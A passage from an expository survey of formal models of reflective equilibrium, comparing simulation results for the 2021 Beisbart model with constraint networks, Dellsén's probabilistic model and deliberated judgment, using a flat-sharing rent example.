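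The distinction between the fixed point and the optimum matters for constructed values. If a procedure makes a person's values, it is natural to think that the person values the fixed point it reaches, and merely could have come to value the optimum it missed. But a score is also part of what defines the procedure, and it would be odd to tell people that their values are those of a state that scores lower than the optimum.

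### How often runs reached an optimum in 2021

To see how common such dead ends are, Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first set, they kept the seven sentences, the arguments and the weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, and drew the initial judgments at random. Of the fixed points, 95 percent were global optima, and 75 percent of those optima were full equilibria, so about 71 percent of all fixed points were full equilibria. In the second set, they used the initial judgments of their four cases and drew the weights at random. Of these fixed points, 88 percent were global optima, and 65 percent of those optima were full equilibria, so the share of full equilibria among all fixed points was about 57 percent.

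The paper concludes that the process is likely to lead to a global optimum or even a full equilibrium. The evidence for this general conclusion is narrow, since all 1,000 runs used the same seven sentences and the same arguments. These were designed around two strong principles, each of which settles six of the seven sentences, and many topics have no such principles.

### A larger test

Freivogel and Cacean's technical report from 2024 provides a much broader test. Beside the original model, they examined three variants, which arise from two independent changes:

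- Shape of the measures. The original squares the penalties in account, systematicity and faithfulness, while the linear version does not.
- Width of the search. In the original, the person considers all theories or all sets of judgments at each step, though only one kind at a time, which the report calls semi-global search. In local search, the person can change their stance on only one sentence at each step.

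For each pool size from six to nine sentences, the researchers generated 50 random sets of arguments and 20 random sets of initial judgments. Each argument had one or two premises. About 55 percent of the sets of initial judgments were consistent with the arguments. Each weight ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, which allowed 36 combinations. With the four variants, this made 576,000 setups. When options tied, the program followed all of them instead of choosing at random, which produced more than 4.1 million runs. The researchers set limits of 400 runs per setup and 100 steps per run, and 2,765 setups exceeded them.

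They used rethon, a Python package that implements the model and reproduces the original program's results. Beisbart, Betz and colleagues distribute it as *A Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. The package has moved from alpha releases to version 1.0.0, but its documentation, *Rethon*, still describes it as based on the 2021 model.

The next table gives the averages over all weights, with each distinct fixed point of a setup counted once, however many runs led to it.

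| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that some run reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibria | Fixed points with consistent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (squared, semi-global) | 76% | 49% | 9% | 73% |
| Linear, semi-global | 73% | 33% | 23% | 73% |
| Squared, local | 33% | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Linear, local | 45% | 14% | 20% | 82% |

In the original model, three out of four fixed points are global optima, so dead ends like the one in the example above are a minority but not rare. About half of the global optima are never reached by any run. A setup can have many tied optima and a person needs only one, so these omissions matter mainly to somebody who wants to survey all the best positions open to Maria.

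The share of full equilibria is far below the 2021 figures. The report also breaks the results down by weights, so we can check whether averaging over all the weights explains the gap. Two of the tested combinations lie on either side of the weights in the 2021 paper, and two others lie on either side of those Freivogel chose in his work on the model (0.55, 0.35 and 0.10). The following table shows the original model's fixed points for these four combinations, with the weights in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The last column covers only runs that began with inconsistent judgments.

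| Weights | Global optima | Full equilibria | Consistent judgments | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 66% | 15% | 79% | 62% |
| 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.10 | 57% | 31% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 46% | 35% | 94% | 88% |
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 45% | 44% | 100% | 99% |

With weights close to those of the 2021 paper, 15 to 31 percent of the fixed points are full equilibria, compared with about 71 percent in the paper's first set of simulations. The weights cannot explain a gap this large. The two studies count end points somewhat differently, but the most likely explanation is that the hand-made example suits the method better than random arguments do. Real topics presumably lie in between, because people look for principles that cover many cases.

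The table also shows that as account gains weight at the expense of systematicity, the judgments become more consistent, but fewer fixed points are global optima. With the weights in the last row, the judgments match the theory exactly at 94 percent of the fixed points, but only 44 percent are full equilibria. Most of the others resemble the dead end described above, where the judgments fit the theory but the model can't reach a better state.

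### Does the process remove contradictions?

Someone who has to act on a set of judgments may care more about avoiding contradictions than about reaching an optimum. The model allows judgments that contradict each other given the arguments that connect them. Only the account criterion discourages such contradictions, because a consistent theory cannot match inconsistent judgments.

In the original model, 96 percent of the fixed points reached from consistent judgments are also consistent, but only 46 percent of those reached from inconsistent judgments are. Freivogel and Cacean call the overall results on consistency "satisfactorily high". That seems generous, given that critics accuse reflective equilibrium of returning people's prejudices in a tidier form. People who use the method to reconcile their judgments should know when the result still contains a contradiction.

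The weights largely determine whether the original model removes the contradictions. Where faithfulness weighs more than account, it removes them in fewer than half of these cases, and with some weights in almost none. With account at 0.60 and faithfulness at 0.10, it removes nearly all of them. A designer can therefore get consistent output by choosing suitable weights, but those weights also make it easier for a theory to override what the person said.

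### The tipping line

In the linear variants, the change is abrupt. Freivogel and Cacean prove that everything turns on whether account or faithfulness has the larger weight:

- If account weighs more, the judgments at every global optimum are exactly the content of the theory. All global optima are then full equilibria, and no contradictions remain.
- If faithfulness weighs more, every global optimum preserves all the initial judgments, including any contradictions among them.

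They call the boundary between these regions a tipping line. Fixed points divide in the same way under both semi-global and local search, though a fixed point whose judgments match its theory may still not be optimal.

The proof goes sentence by sentence. If a person accepts a sentence that the theory rejects, changing this judgment to match the theory removes a penalty of 1 from account and adds at most 1 to faithfulness. In the linear version, each penalty lowers its measure by 1/N, regardless of how many others there are. The person therefore gains from the change whenever account has more weight than faithfulness, and the same reasoning applies to every other sentence on which judgments and theory differ. If faithfulness has more weight, the person gains by restoring any lost initial judgment, for the same reason.

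The argument fails with squared measures, because the penalty for each departure depends on how many the person has already made. This is why, in case C, the person dropped s3 only if account weighed more than three times as much as faithfulness. With linear measures and the same theory, the person would drop s3 whenever account weighed more than faithfulness.

When the weights for account and faithfulness are equal, giving up a judgment can score the same as keeping it, so ties become more common. With weights of 0.10 for account, 0.80 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the linear version has an average of 41 global optima per setup. Moving 0.10 from systematicity to faithfulness lowers the average to 3.

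The linear version is attractive for constructing values because it guarantees consistent output if account outweighs faithfulness. But a tiny change in the weights can have drastic effects. With account at 0.31 and faithfulness at 0.30, a person must give up every judgment that the theory does not imply. If the numbers are reversed, the same person keeps every initial judgment, including any that contradict each other. Freivogel and Cacean point out that the exact weights still matter on either side of the point where the two are equal, since they influence which theory and judgments the person ends up with. This answers the objection that the weights only offer a choice between two outcomes, but the jump at that point remains just as large.

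The linear version also produces more trivial outcomes, in which a single judgment is also the whole theory. With the two combinations of weights on either side of those in the 2021 paper, 56 and 45 percent of the linear version's fixed points are trivial under semi-global search, compared with 5 and 9 percent in the original model. This is probably because giving up four initial judgments reduces faithfulness sixteen times as much as giving up one when the penalty is squared, but only four times as much in the linear version. Squaring may therefore have a motivation that Freivogel and Cacean did not see, which is to stop the person from giving up nearly all their initial judgments for the sake of simplicity.

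### The cost of looking at everything

Semi-global search is feasible only for small topics, because each additional sentence triples the number of possible sets of judgments. Nine sentences allow 19,683 sets. Rechnitzer's reconstruction of an article on the trolley problem by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson has 25 sentences, not counting negations, so there are 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, candidate sets each time the person revises the judgments. A computer that scored a million candidates a second would need almost ten days for one revision.

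Local search avoids this explosion. If the person can change their stance on at most one sentence at each step, there are 2N + 1 candidates, or 51 for 25 sentences. Runs take more steps because each step changes less, but the total effort remains small. Local search is also more like what people do. Maria would consider giving up equal rent or accepting the heating charge, but she would hardly rethink her whole view of the flat each time.

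Local search can't make changes that help only in combination. Suppose two principles together imply several of Maria's judgments, but neither implies any of them on its own. Adding just one makes the theory less simple and explains nothing, so she never adds the first. Freivogel and Cacean's results fit this explanation. With squared measures, the gap between local and semi-global search widens as more of the arguments have two premises instead of one.

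How much local search loses depends heavily on the weights. At 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, local search with squared measures does as well as semi-global search, and 66 percent of its fixed points are global optima. At 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, only 26 percent are, compared with 45 percent for semi-global search. So the weights that best remove contradictions are among those where considering only one sentence at a time substantially lowers the share of global optima.

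The linear local variant appears to do much better if one counts runs instead of distinct fixed points, because many runs end at the same few fixed points. Of its runs, 54 percent end at a global optimum, 48 percent at a full equilibrium and 95 percent with consistent judgments. But nearly a third end in a trivial state, which explains some of this success, since hardly any judgments are left to reconcile.

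Local search is meant for large topics, but the evidence for it is weakest there. As the pool grows from six to nine sentences, the share of local search's fixed points that are global optima declines, while the share for semi-global search stays roughly level. Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending any of their results to larger pools. With 25 sentences, a local search could run in moments, but checking whether it had found the best state would require the full search that local search was designed to avoid.

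The researchers suggest letting the person change several sentences at once, backtrack from dead ends, or sometimes move at random. With 25 sentences, allowing up to two changes per step would raise the number of candidates from 51 to 1,251, and allowing up to three would raise it to 19,651, about as many as in a semi-global search over nine sentences. A computer can handle that many, but whether it would be enough to find the optimum on a topic of realistic size remains to be tested. They propose testing this on pools larger than their own but still small enough to search completely.

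## Other formalisations: constraint networks, probabilities and stable arguments

The 2021 model treats reflection as a trade-off between account, systematicity and faithfulness. Other researchers have formalised reflective equilibrium without these measures. Some represent a person's views as a network of sentences that support or exclude each other, some start from how probable the person finds each claim, and some look for arguments that the person would never consider defeated.

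### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) propose a single definition of coherence for problems as different as interpreting a picture, judging a scientific theory and justifying an ethical principle. The input is a set of elements, which in ethics are principles and judgments. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if they fit together, for instance because a principle justifies a judgment, and a negative constraint if they are inconsistent. Each constraint has a weight for its strength.

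The task is to find the most coherent partition of the elements into accepted and rejected ones. A partition satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements on the same side, and a negative constraint if it puts them on opposite sides. Its coherence, W, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies.

Thagard and Verbeurgt illustrate this with four elements, to which we can give a content from Maria's flat:

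- e1: Each tenant pays for what he or she uses.
- e2: Each tenant pays according to income.
- e3: The tenant of the dark room should pay less.
- e4: The tenant of the largest room, who also earns the most, should pay the most.

The two principles, e1 and e2, exclude each other. Both support e4, but only e1 supports e3. This gives three positive constraints and one negative constraint. No partition satisfies all four, because if e1 and e2 are on opposite sides, e4 can be on the same side as only one of them.

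The table gives W for seven of the 16 possible partitions. In the first column of scores, every constraint has a weight of 1. In the second, the conflict between the principles has a weight of 2, and accepting either of the judgments e3 and e4 adds 1.

| Accepted elements | Equal weights | Stronger conflict, judgments favoured |
|---|---|---|
| e1, e3, e4 | 3 | **6** |
| e1, e3 | 3 | 5 |
| e2, e4 | 3 | 5 |
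| e1, e2, e3, e4 | 3 | 5 |
| e2 | 3 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 3 |
| e2, e3, e4 | 2 | 5 |

With equal weights, six partitions tie for the best score, including the one that accepts everything and the one that rejects everything. Thagard and Verbeurgt report that their better algorithms accept e1, e3 and e4, but the definition alone doesn't single out this answer. Doubling the weight of the conflict still leaves four partitions tied. Favouring the judgments without doubling that weight would leave the intended answer tied with one that accepts both rival principles.

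Some of these ties arise because the constraints are symmetric. If we swap the accepted and rejected elements of any partition, it satisfies the same constraints. The computation therefore shows which elements belong together but not which group to accept. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, had this problem when analysing the televised argument between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in February 2025. The best partition of six propositions separated three in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about Russia's broken agreements. To decide which three to accept, he gave priority to the one proposition he regarded as an established fact. When an argument contains no such fact, he leaves the choice to the user.

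Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem "discriminating" if it favours some elements without guaranteeing their acceptance. In science they favour observations, because the world partly causes them. They admit it is harder to say which elements to favour in ethics. Favouring Maria's initial judgments would tie the result to her starting point, somewhat as faithfulness does in the 2021 model. But someone has to decide which judgments to favour and how strongly, and that reopens the dispute about which judgments to filter out.

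### How the network finds an answer

Checking every partition is easy with four elements, but 100 elements allow more than 10³⁰ partitions. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every case. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore approximate the best partition with a simple neural network.

Each element becomes a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Each constraint becomes a link between units, with a positive strength for a positive constraint and a negative strength for a negative one. All units start with a small positive activation, such as 0.01, and the program updates them together in cycles. In each cycle, a unit's net input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the strength of the link. The unit's activation shrinks by a small proportion, say 5 percent, and then moves towards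 1 if the net input is positive or towards −1 if it is negative. When the activations stop changing, the elements with an activation above 0 count as accepted.

We can apply this rule to Maria's case with strengths of 0.1 for the positive links and −0.2 for the negative link, plus a constant input of 0.1 to the two judgments. The activation of e2 (pay by income) rises at first, because e4 supports it, and peaks at about 0.06 after seven cycles. By then e1 has a higher activation, because both judgments support it, and the negative link between the principles starts to push e2 down. The activation of e2 falls below 0 in the twelfth cycle. The activations settle at about 0.85 for e1, −0.67 for e2, 0.79 for e3 and 0.70 for e4. The network therefore accepts e1, e3 and e4 and rejects e2, which is the partition that scores 6 in the table.

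The network can settle on a partition that is not the best, and there is no proof that it will settle at all. However, it settled within 200 cycles in every case Thagard and Verbeurgt tried, including networks with more than 400 units and 10,000 links. They also adapted a slower technique that guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the highest possible W. Its results in their tests were equivalent to the network's, except in how it handled ties.

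Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, object to using such shortcuts to explain how people achieve coherence when the underlying problem is intractable. A similar objection applies to constructed values, because if a person's values are by definition the most coherent partition, a shortcut that ends at another partition has not found them. A guarantee about W does not help much, because partitions with similar scores can differ in what they accept. In Maria's case, accepting e2, e3 and e4 scores 5, or 83 percent of the maximum, but adopts the opposite principle.

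### Where constraint networks break

A constraint links only two elements. Suppose Maria wants an internet that is cleaner, faster and below a certain monthly cost, and she can have any two of these but not all three. No two of her wishes conflict, so the network contains no negative constraint and accepting all three looks fully coherent. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge this limitation in a note. The 2021 model avoids it because an argument can have several premises. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) describes an extension that handles such cases by replacing the links with weighted logical clauses.

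The best partition can also contain contradictions, since satisfying one constraint may add less to the score than satisfying several others. In Huntsman and Thomas's example of nine sentences about Dutch cities, four partitions tie for the best score. One of them puts "The Hague is the capital" and "Nijmegen is the capital" on the same side. The set that correctly has Amsterdam as the capital and The Hague as the seat of parliament scores slightly lower than the best.

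Until recently, researchers almost always built these networks by hand, so the results depended heavily on their own sense of which propositions fit together. Huntsman has a language model extract the main propositions from a text and rate, usually 25 to 50 times, how well they fit together. He then takes the median ratings. He also compared ratings by ChatGPT 4 with those in an older, handmade network about the *USS Vincennes*, the American warship whose captain had to decide in 1988 whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. The handmade network treated "the aircraft was an F-14" and "the aircraft was taking off" as inconsistent for technical reasons, although they are obviously consistent. Automation removes some errors of this kind, but it doesn't determine how much weight a person would want to give each constraint.

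### A coherence model for ethical decisions

Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker (2017), in *Computational models of ethical decision-making*, apply Thagard's approach to machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial systems take ethical considerations into account. They review existing methods and propose one that combines reflective equilibrium with "multi-coherence" theory, in which several kinds of coherence interact. One kind might concern how well an action serves a goal, and another how well a judgment follows from a principle. The method treats all these relations as constraints, so a system can assess several ethical principles at once and resolve conflicts between them differently in different contexts.

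The abstract presents this as a method and reports no test of it. According to Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, it was meant to support an artificial ethical advisor and the design of decision-making models. They themselves deny that wide reflective equilibrium provides anything close to an algorithm for moral decisions. They propose that humans and AI systems reflect together, with the human making the final decision.

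A more basic doubt is whether coherence can serve this purpose in ethics at all. In *Computation, Coherence, and Ethical Reasoning*, Guarini (2007) argues against the role Thagard gives coherence in practical reasoning. He concludes that coherence is less useful for understanding moral reasoning than its advocates think, though he does not reject computer models, or coherence in every context.

### Do these models need a separate theory?

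Reflective equilibrium is supposed to be an agreement between judgments and theory. In a constraint network, both are elements of the same kind, and a single computation sorts them all. One can object that this describes a coherent set of opinions but leaves out how we adjust judgments and theory, as two different things, to each other.

A defender can reply that the line between judgments and principles was never sharp. Judgments can be general, and in the 2021 model a principle can concern a single case. A modeller who wants to distinguish them can favour the judgments, as in Maria's example. Putting everything in one network also helps with wide equilibrium. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest linking ethical principles to empirical beliefs, such as those about human nature. A firm judgment could then count against a background belief as well as the reverse, whereas in the 2021 model the influence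 runs only one way.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the general definition of a constraint network has no counterpart to a theory's content or its systematicity. Accepting a principle does not commit the person to its consequences unless the modeller has included them as elements, and ten narrow principles can be as coherent as one broad one. The output is a list of accepted sentences. If Maria's flatmates later disagree about a parking space, a theory might help them where a list may not.

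### Dellsén's Optimality Model

In *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium*, Dellsén treats judgments and theories as different attitudes. Judgments are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Theories consist of claims that a person accepts, which means that the person, as a policy, uses them as premises when deciding what to do or think. Acceptance is all or nothing, and a person can accept a claim without being confident that it is true.

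Dellsén uses credences mainly because people hold some judgments more firmly than others, and this should affect which theory they adopt. Suppose one theory implies that killing an innocent person is wrong but doesn't imply this about killing a mass murderer, while the reverse is true of another theory. Someone who thinks both killings are wrong would still prefer the first theory, other things being equal. The 2021 model cannot represent this preference.

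If accepting a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold, such as 0.75, a person can accept each of two claims but not their conjunction, which makes no sense for premises that one wants to reason from together. For example, if two independent claims each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true is only 0.64.

Dellsén therefore compares complete theories. He starts with a set of questions about the topic and calls a theory comprehensive if it settles every possible answer to each of them. A person is in reflective equilibrium if two conditions hold:

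1. The person's credences obey the laws of probability.
2. Everything the person accepts follows from a comprehensive theory that is, by the person's own credences, more probable than any other comprehensive theory.

All accepted claims follow from one consistent theory, so they cannot contradict each other, and the person can also accept whatever follows from them.

Suppose Maria asks whether the dark room deserves a discount and whether the person who works from home should pay extra for heating. The first column of numbers below gives her credences. The last two columns show how they might divide if she also asks whether long-term guests should pay.

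| Comprehensive theory | Credence | Guests pay | Guests do not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount and heating charge | **0.40** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Discount, no heating charge | 0.35 | **0.33** | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Heating charge, no discount | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two questions, the most probable theory includes both the discount and the heating charge, so Maria accepts both, even though her credence in the heating charge is only 0.40. Dellsén regards this as a virtue of his model. Philosophers often accept an implausible consequence of a theory they find better overall than its rivals, and in his model they can do so without pretending that the consequence is plausible.

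With the third question added, the most probable theory includes the discount and a contribution from guests, but no heating charge. Maria has reversed her position on heating although her credence in the charge is still 0.40. This happens because she is undecided about guests if there is a heating charge but nearly certain if there isn't. The new question therefore divides the probability of the theory with the charge evenly between two theories, while nearly all the probability of the theory without it goes to one. Her position on heating thus depends on which other questions are on the list, which is a less welcome feature of this approach. The 2021 model depends on the sentence pool in a similar way, but here adding a question can change Maria's answer without giving her any new reason for or against the charge.

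### Ties and the source of the credences

If two comprehensive theories tie for the highest probability, Maria cannot accept anything under the model as Dellsén states it, since neither theory is more probable than all the others. He is unsure how to treat such cases, but offers an amendment under which she may accept whatever follows from every tied theory. If the two theories with the discount both had a credence of 0.375, she could accept the discount and leave heating open. This is sensible for someone who must act, because it identifies what is settled. The 2021 model would instead list the tied optima as separate outcomes.

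To deal with near ties, an optional stricter rule lets Maria accept a claim only if the best theory is *much* more probable than the best theory that denies the claim. In the original two-question example, the ratio is 0.40 to 0.25 for the discount and 0.40 to 0.35 for the heating charge. If "much more" meant at least 1.5 times as probable, she could accept the discount but not the charge.

The person supplies the credences, which can start at any values and need only obey the laws of probability by the time the person reaches equilibrium. Dellsén gives no procedure for getting there, and Brun and colleagues point out that a method would still have to lead people step by step from incoherent credences to coherent ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, by contrast, model the process with simulated agents who revise a rule as cases arrive. There are usually many ways to repair incoherent credences,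 and the Optimality Model has no equivalent of faithfulness that would favour the one that changes least. It also has no separate measure of systematicity, so Dellsén relies on other philosophers' arguments that, given plausible credences, simpler and more unified theories tend to be more probable.

For constructed values, the more serious problem is what the credences are about. A credence of 0.40 in the heating charge is a degree of confidence that there should be such a charge. This is easy to understand if there is a fact about fair shares, but if Maria's values do not exist until the procedure produces them, it is unclear what she is uncertain about. Dellsén allows that moral sentences may be true only in a thin sense, in which calling a sentence true adds little to asserting it, but he still needs them to be things one can believe to a degree. Her credences could be forecasts of what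 she would conclude after reflection, but then the model would need the result of reflection as its input. Confidence also differs from importance. Maria may be certain that the heating charge is petty and still be willing to give up that judgment before any other, because so little depends on it.

The model is also hard to apply to large topics. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million comprehensive theories, and nobody has a credence in each. Dellsén says the person need not have formulated these theories, and suspects that no ethicist has formulated a fully comprehensive one. This is acceptable in a definition of the end state, but a program would need some way to estimate the probabilities.

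### Deliberated judgment

*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) starts with a person who asks an analyst for help with a decision, and an analyst who wants to recommend something the person would really endorse. Cailloux and Meinard draw on Goodman and Rawls for the idea that an opinion deserves special attention if it remains stable when new considerations arise, though they do not claim to capture everything about reflective equilibrium.

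The framework requires a set of arguments and a list of claims the person wants to decide about. The set of arguments can contain all those available at the time or, more ambitiously, all that anyone could ever raise. An argument supports a claim if the person thinks the claim should be accepted when the argument holds. One argument trumps another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. Because people change their minds with their mood or what they have just heard, Cailloux and Meinard distinguish between trumping in at least one state of mind and trumping in all of them.

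They then define three terms:

- An argument is decisive if no other argument trumps it in any state of mind.
- A claim is justifiable if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- A claim is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every state of mind.

The person's deliberated judgment is the set of justifiable claims. Suppose Maria hears the argument that her flatmate, who works from home, should pay extra for using the most heating. She finds this convincing until someone objects that everybody comes home to a warm flat. She then learns that the flat would warm up within minutes, and decides that the objection fails. The original argument is not decisive, since the objection once trumped it. But a longer argument that mentions the objection and answers it may be decisive. If it is, the heating charge is justifiable for Maria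 even if she has never heard the longer argument and currently rejects the charge.

Two incompatible claims can both be justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard give the example of someone with two equally credible weather forecasts, one predicting rain and the other no rain. If the person knows nothing else relevant, both predictions belong to the deliberated judgment. Cailloux and Meinard consider it part of the analyst's job to reveal such situations, but the person still has to choose. A claim can also be neither justifiable nor untenable, for instance if every argument for it has a counterargument but at least one of those arguments has no decisive counterargument.

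### What an analyst could test

The definitions refer to all arguments and all states of mind, which nobody can observe. The analyst can only show Maria two arguments and ask whether one trumps the other. If she answers yes, the analyst knows that it does so in her current state of mind. No number of answers can directly establish that an argument never trumps another.

The analyst therefore builds a model of the debate and checks its predictions. The model specifies which claims have support and which arguments answer which. It passes if three things hold:

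1. When it uses an argument to support a claim, Maria agrees that the argument supports it.
2. When she thinks a counterargument trumps that argument, the model contains a reply that she thinks trumps the counterargument.
3. When an argument supports a claim that has no support in the model, the model contains a counterargument that she thinks trumps it.

A single exchange can refute the model, if a flatmate raises an objection that Maria finds convincing and the model contains no reply that satisfies her. The other formalisms have no comparable test, because if someone dislikes the outcome of the 2021 model, that shows only that the weights or the sentence pool may need changing.

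Cailloux and Meinard prove that a model that passes the test correctly captures Maria's deliberated judgment, provided that her reactions and the set of arguments meet four conditions. Her view of whether one argument trumps another may waver only if some third argument trumps the first. Whenever a decisive argument defeats an objection to another argument, there must be an improved version of that other argument that the objection does not trump. No argument may have infinitely many counterarguments, and chains of arguments that trump each other may not be endless or circular. Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic", since even slight rewordings multiply the counterarguments and an ambiguous phrase can create a circle.

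A second theorem needs only weaker versions of the conditions, and only for a selected set of arguments that covers the topic. Any argument outside the set must be replaceable by arguments inside it or trumped by an argument that no decisive argument in the set defeats. This is more realistic, but the analyst cannot fully verify it by questioning Maria, because the arguments that matter are ones nobody has thought of. Cailloux and Meinard suggest treating the conditions as assumptions about rational people, as hypotheses to test on many people, or as rules that the person agrees to follow, such as not changing her mind because of her mood. Their paper gives hypothetical examples, such as a politician deciding whether to support more spending on biodiversity, but no application to a real person.

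The framework also cannot distinguish a good argument from a flawed one that always persuades. If Maria would never recognise the flaw in an argument, that argument counts as decisive for her. Cailloux and Meinard accept this because they want the result to reflect the person's own standards, not the analyst's. A constructivist may welcome that, but the result then depends on who writes the arguments and how skilfully.

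### Comparing the formalisms

| Formalism | Tie to initial judgments | Several outcomes | Degrees of conviction | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 model | Yes, through faithfulness | Yes, different fixed points and tied optima | No | Full search tested up to nine sentences; larger topics need local search |
| Constraint network | Only if the modeller favours those judgments | Yes, tied partitions | Yes, through weights and activations | Approximate answers for hundreds of elements |
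| Optimality Model | No limit on how far credences may move | No; a tie leaves only shared claims or none | Yes, as credences | Number of theories doubles with each yes-or-no question; no algorithm |
| Deliberated judgment | Only through the person's reactions to arguments | Yes, incompatible claims can both be justifiable | No | Depends on how many arguments the analyst can find and the person can assess |

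Some of these gaps are easy to fill. For instance, penalising changes in credence would tie Dellsén's model to the initial judgments. Cailloux and Meinard's test could also supplement the other models, since the test doesn't depend on where a claim came from. If the 2021 model assigned Maria the principle that each pays for what they use, an analyst could show her the best arguments against it and see whether she still accepted it.

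## How far the starting judgments decide the result

Critics have complained since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium only tidies up the opinions a person brings to it. Singer objected that the method tests a moral theory largely by its agreement with earlier judgments that people are unwilling to give up. Brandt, who spoke of re-shuffled prejudices, attributed the problem to checking the judgments only for coherence with each other. *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) discusses this as the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection, which holds that the method has no principled reason to rely on some inputs rather than others, so bad starting judgments lead to bad final ones.

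Singer's early version of the objection rested partly on the idea that some judgments stay fixed, an idea Rawls did not hold. But Freivogel points out in his dissertation that even someone willing to revise any judgment may have little incentive to do so. People can usually remove a contradiction by dropping one or two judgments, and they can account for the rest by listing them as principles. If reflective equilibrium requires no more than that, it will leave most prejudices unchanged.

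A related objection is that people who start far apart will stay far apart, so almost any view could count as justified for somebody. To assess both objections, researchers can use the formal model to check how far judgments move from where they started, whether contradictions survive, how many end points a large number of starting points lead to, and whether two people agree more at the end than at the start. None of these measures can identify a prejudice, because the model treats sentences as symbols without content.

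### A comparison with mere tidying

To decide whether the model changes too little, one needs to know how much a method that really did nothing but tidy would change. Freivogel describes such a method, which he calls streamlining:

1. If the initial judgments contradict each other, keep a consistent selection to which no other initial judgment could be added without a contradiction.
2. Choose as the theory a smallest group of these judgments from which all the others follow.
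3. Accept everything that this theory implies.

Streamlining takes its principles only from the person's initial judgments, so a broad new principle cannot overturn any of them. In the trolley example, the person did not initially accept s4 (let the five die), so streamlining would keep all three judgments and turn each into a principle. The 2021 model does this only under some weights.

Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with streamlining on two measures: the distance between initial and final judgments, and the simplicity of the theory. For contradictions, it uses an even simpler method, which keeps the initial judgments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. The 11,250 setups combine 225 structures, 25 sets of initial judgments and two sets of weights.

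The model did worse than the lazy methods in one comparison and better in the other, both for distance and for contradictions. For simplicity, it did about as well in one and better in the other. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, because the model clearly outperforms the lazy methods under certain weights, typically those that favour account and systematicity over faithfulness.

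This answers the claim that the method can never do more than make the initial judgments more orderly. It doesn't show that the method usually does more, because the critics are right when the weights favour the initial judgments. Two of the measures are also of little use for detecting prejudice, since a person can move far from the initial judgments by giving up the good ones, and a simple theory can be bigoted. The third measure detects contradictions, which are a real fault, but the model can't detect any other kind.

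### Two people with the same arguments

In his largest study, which concerns agreement, Freivogel generated 13,000 random structures, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments of one or two premises. For each structure, he drew two sets of at least three initial judgments, as if two people were thinking about the same topic with the same arguments. Each person reflects without learning what the other thinks. He used the trolley example's weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

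He counted only fixed points that are full equilibria, because he thought critics can't fairly blame the method for results that don't meet its own standard.

Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (77 percent) led to exactly one, while the others led to several because of ties. So when a person reaches a full equilibrium, it is usually the only one the process can reach from their starting point.

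Two people end up agreeing much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27 percent) it was the same one. Freivogel finds this respectable for random structures and random judgments. But he had spread the initial differences within pairs evenly, so some pairs started out almost in agreement and others disagreed about nearly everything. The 27 percent is an average over all these pairs, so it does not measure how often strong disagreement disappears.

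Freivogel concludes that demanding identical results is too strict, and looks at two weaker kinds of agreement. The first is compatibility, which means that one person could accept both people's judgments together without contradiction, given the arguments. In 3,940 pairs, both people reached at least one full equilibrium, which gave 7,368 combinations of end points. Only 7 percent of these combinations came from compatible initial judgments, but 31 percent had compatible end points.

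Part of this rise comes from removing inconsistencies within each person's judgments, not from people moving closer together. If one person's initial judgments are inconsistent, they are automatically incompatible with everybody else's, whereas the judgments in a full equilibrium are consistent by definition. Freivogel notes that initial inconsistency helps explain why so few pairs were compatible at the start. A fairer test would include only pairs in which both people start with consistent judgments.

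The second kind of agreement is similarity, which Freivogel measures sentence by sentence:

similarity = 1 − D / 2N

Here D adds 2 for each sentence on which the two people contradict each other and 1 for each sentence on which only one of them has a view. In the trolley example, if one person accepts s1, s2 and s3 and another accepts s1, not-s2, s3 and s4, D is 3 and their similarity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625.

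Reflection raised the average similarity between people from 0.46 to 0.57. With seven sentences, this lowers D by about 1.5, which is less than turning a single contradiction into agreement would. Pairs of people who started out more alike than other pairs mostly ended up more alike than them too.

Reflection sometimes creates a conflict. Of the combinations that came from compatible initial judgments, 17 percent ended in incompatible ones. According to Freivogel, this happens when any theory that covers both people's judgments would be unattractively complicated, so each person picks a simpler theory and the two theories clash. Suppose Maria wants a discount for the dark room and a flatmate wants the highest earner, who has the largest room, to pay the most. They do not disagree yet, but they soon will if Maria adopts the principle that people pay for what they use and the flatmate adopts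 the principle that people pay according to income.

### Many starting points, few end points

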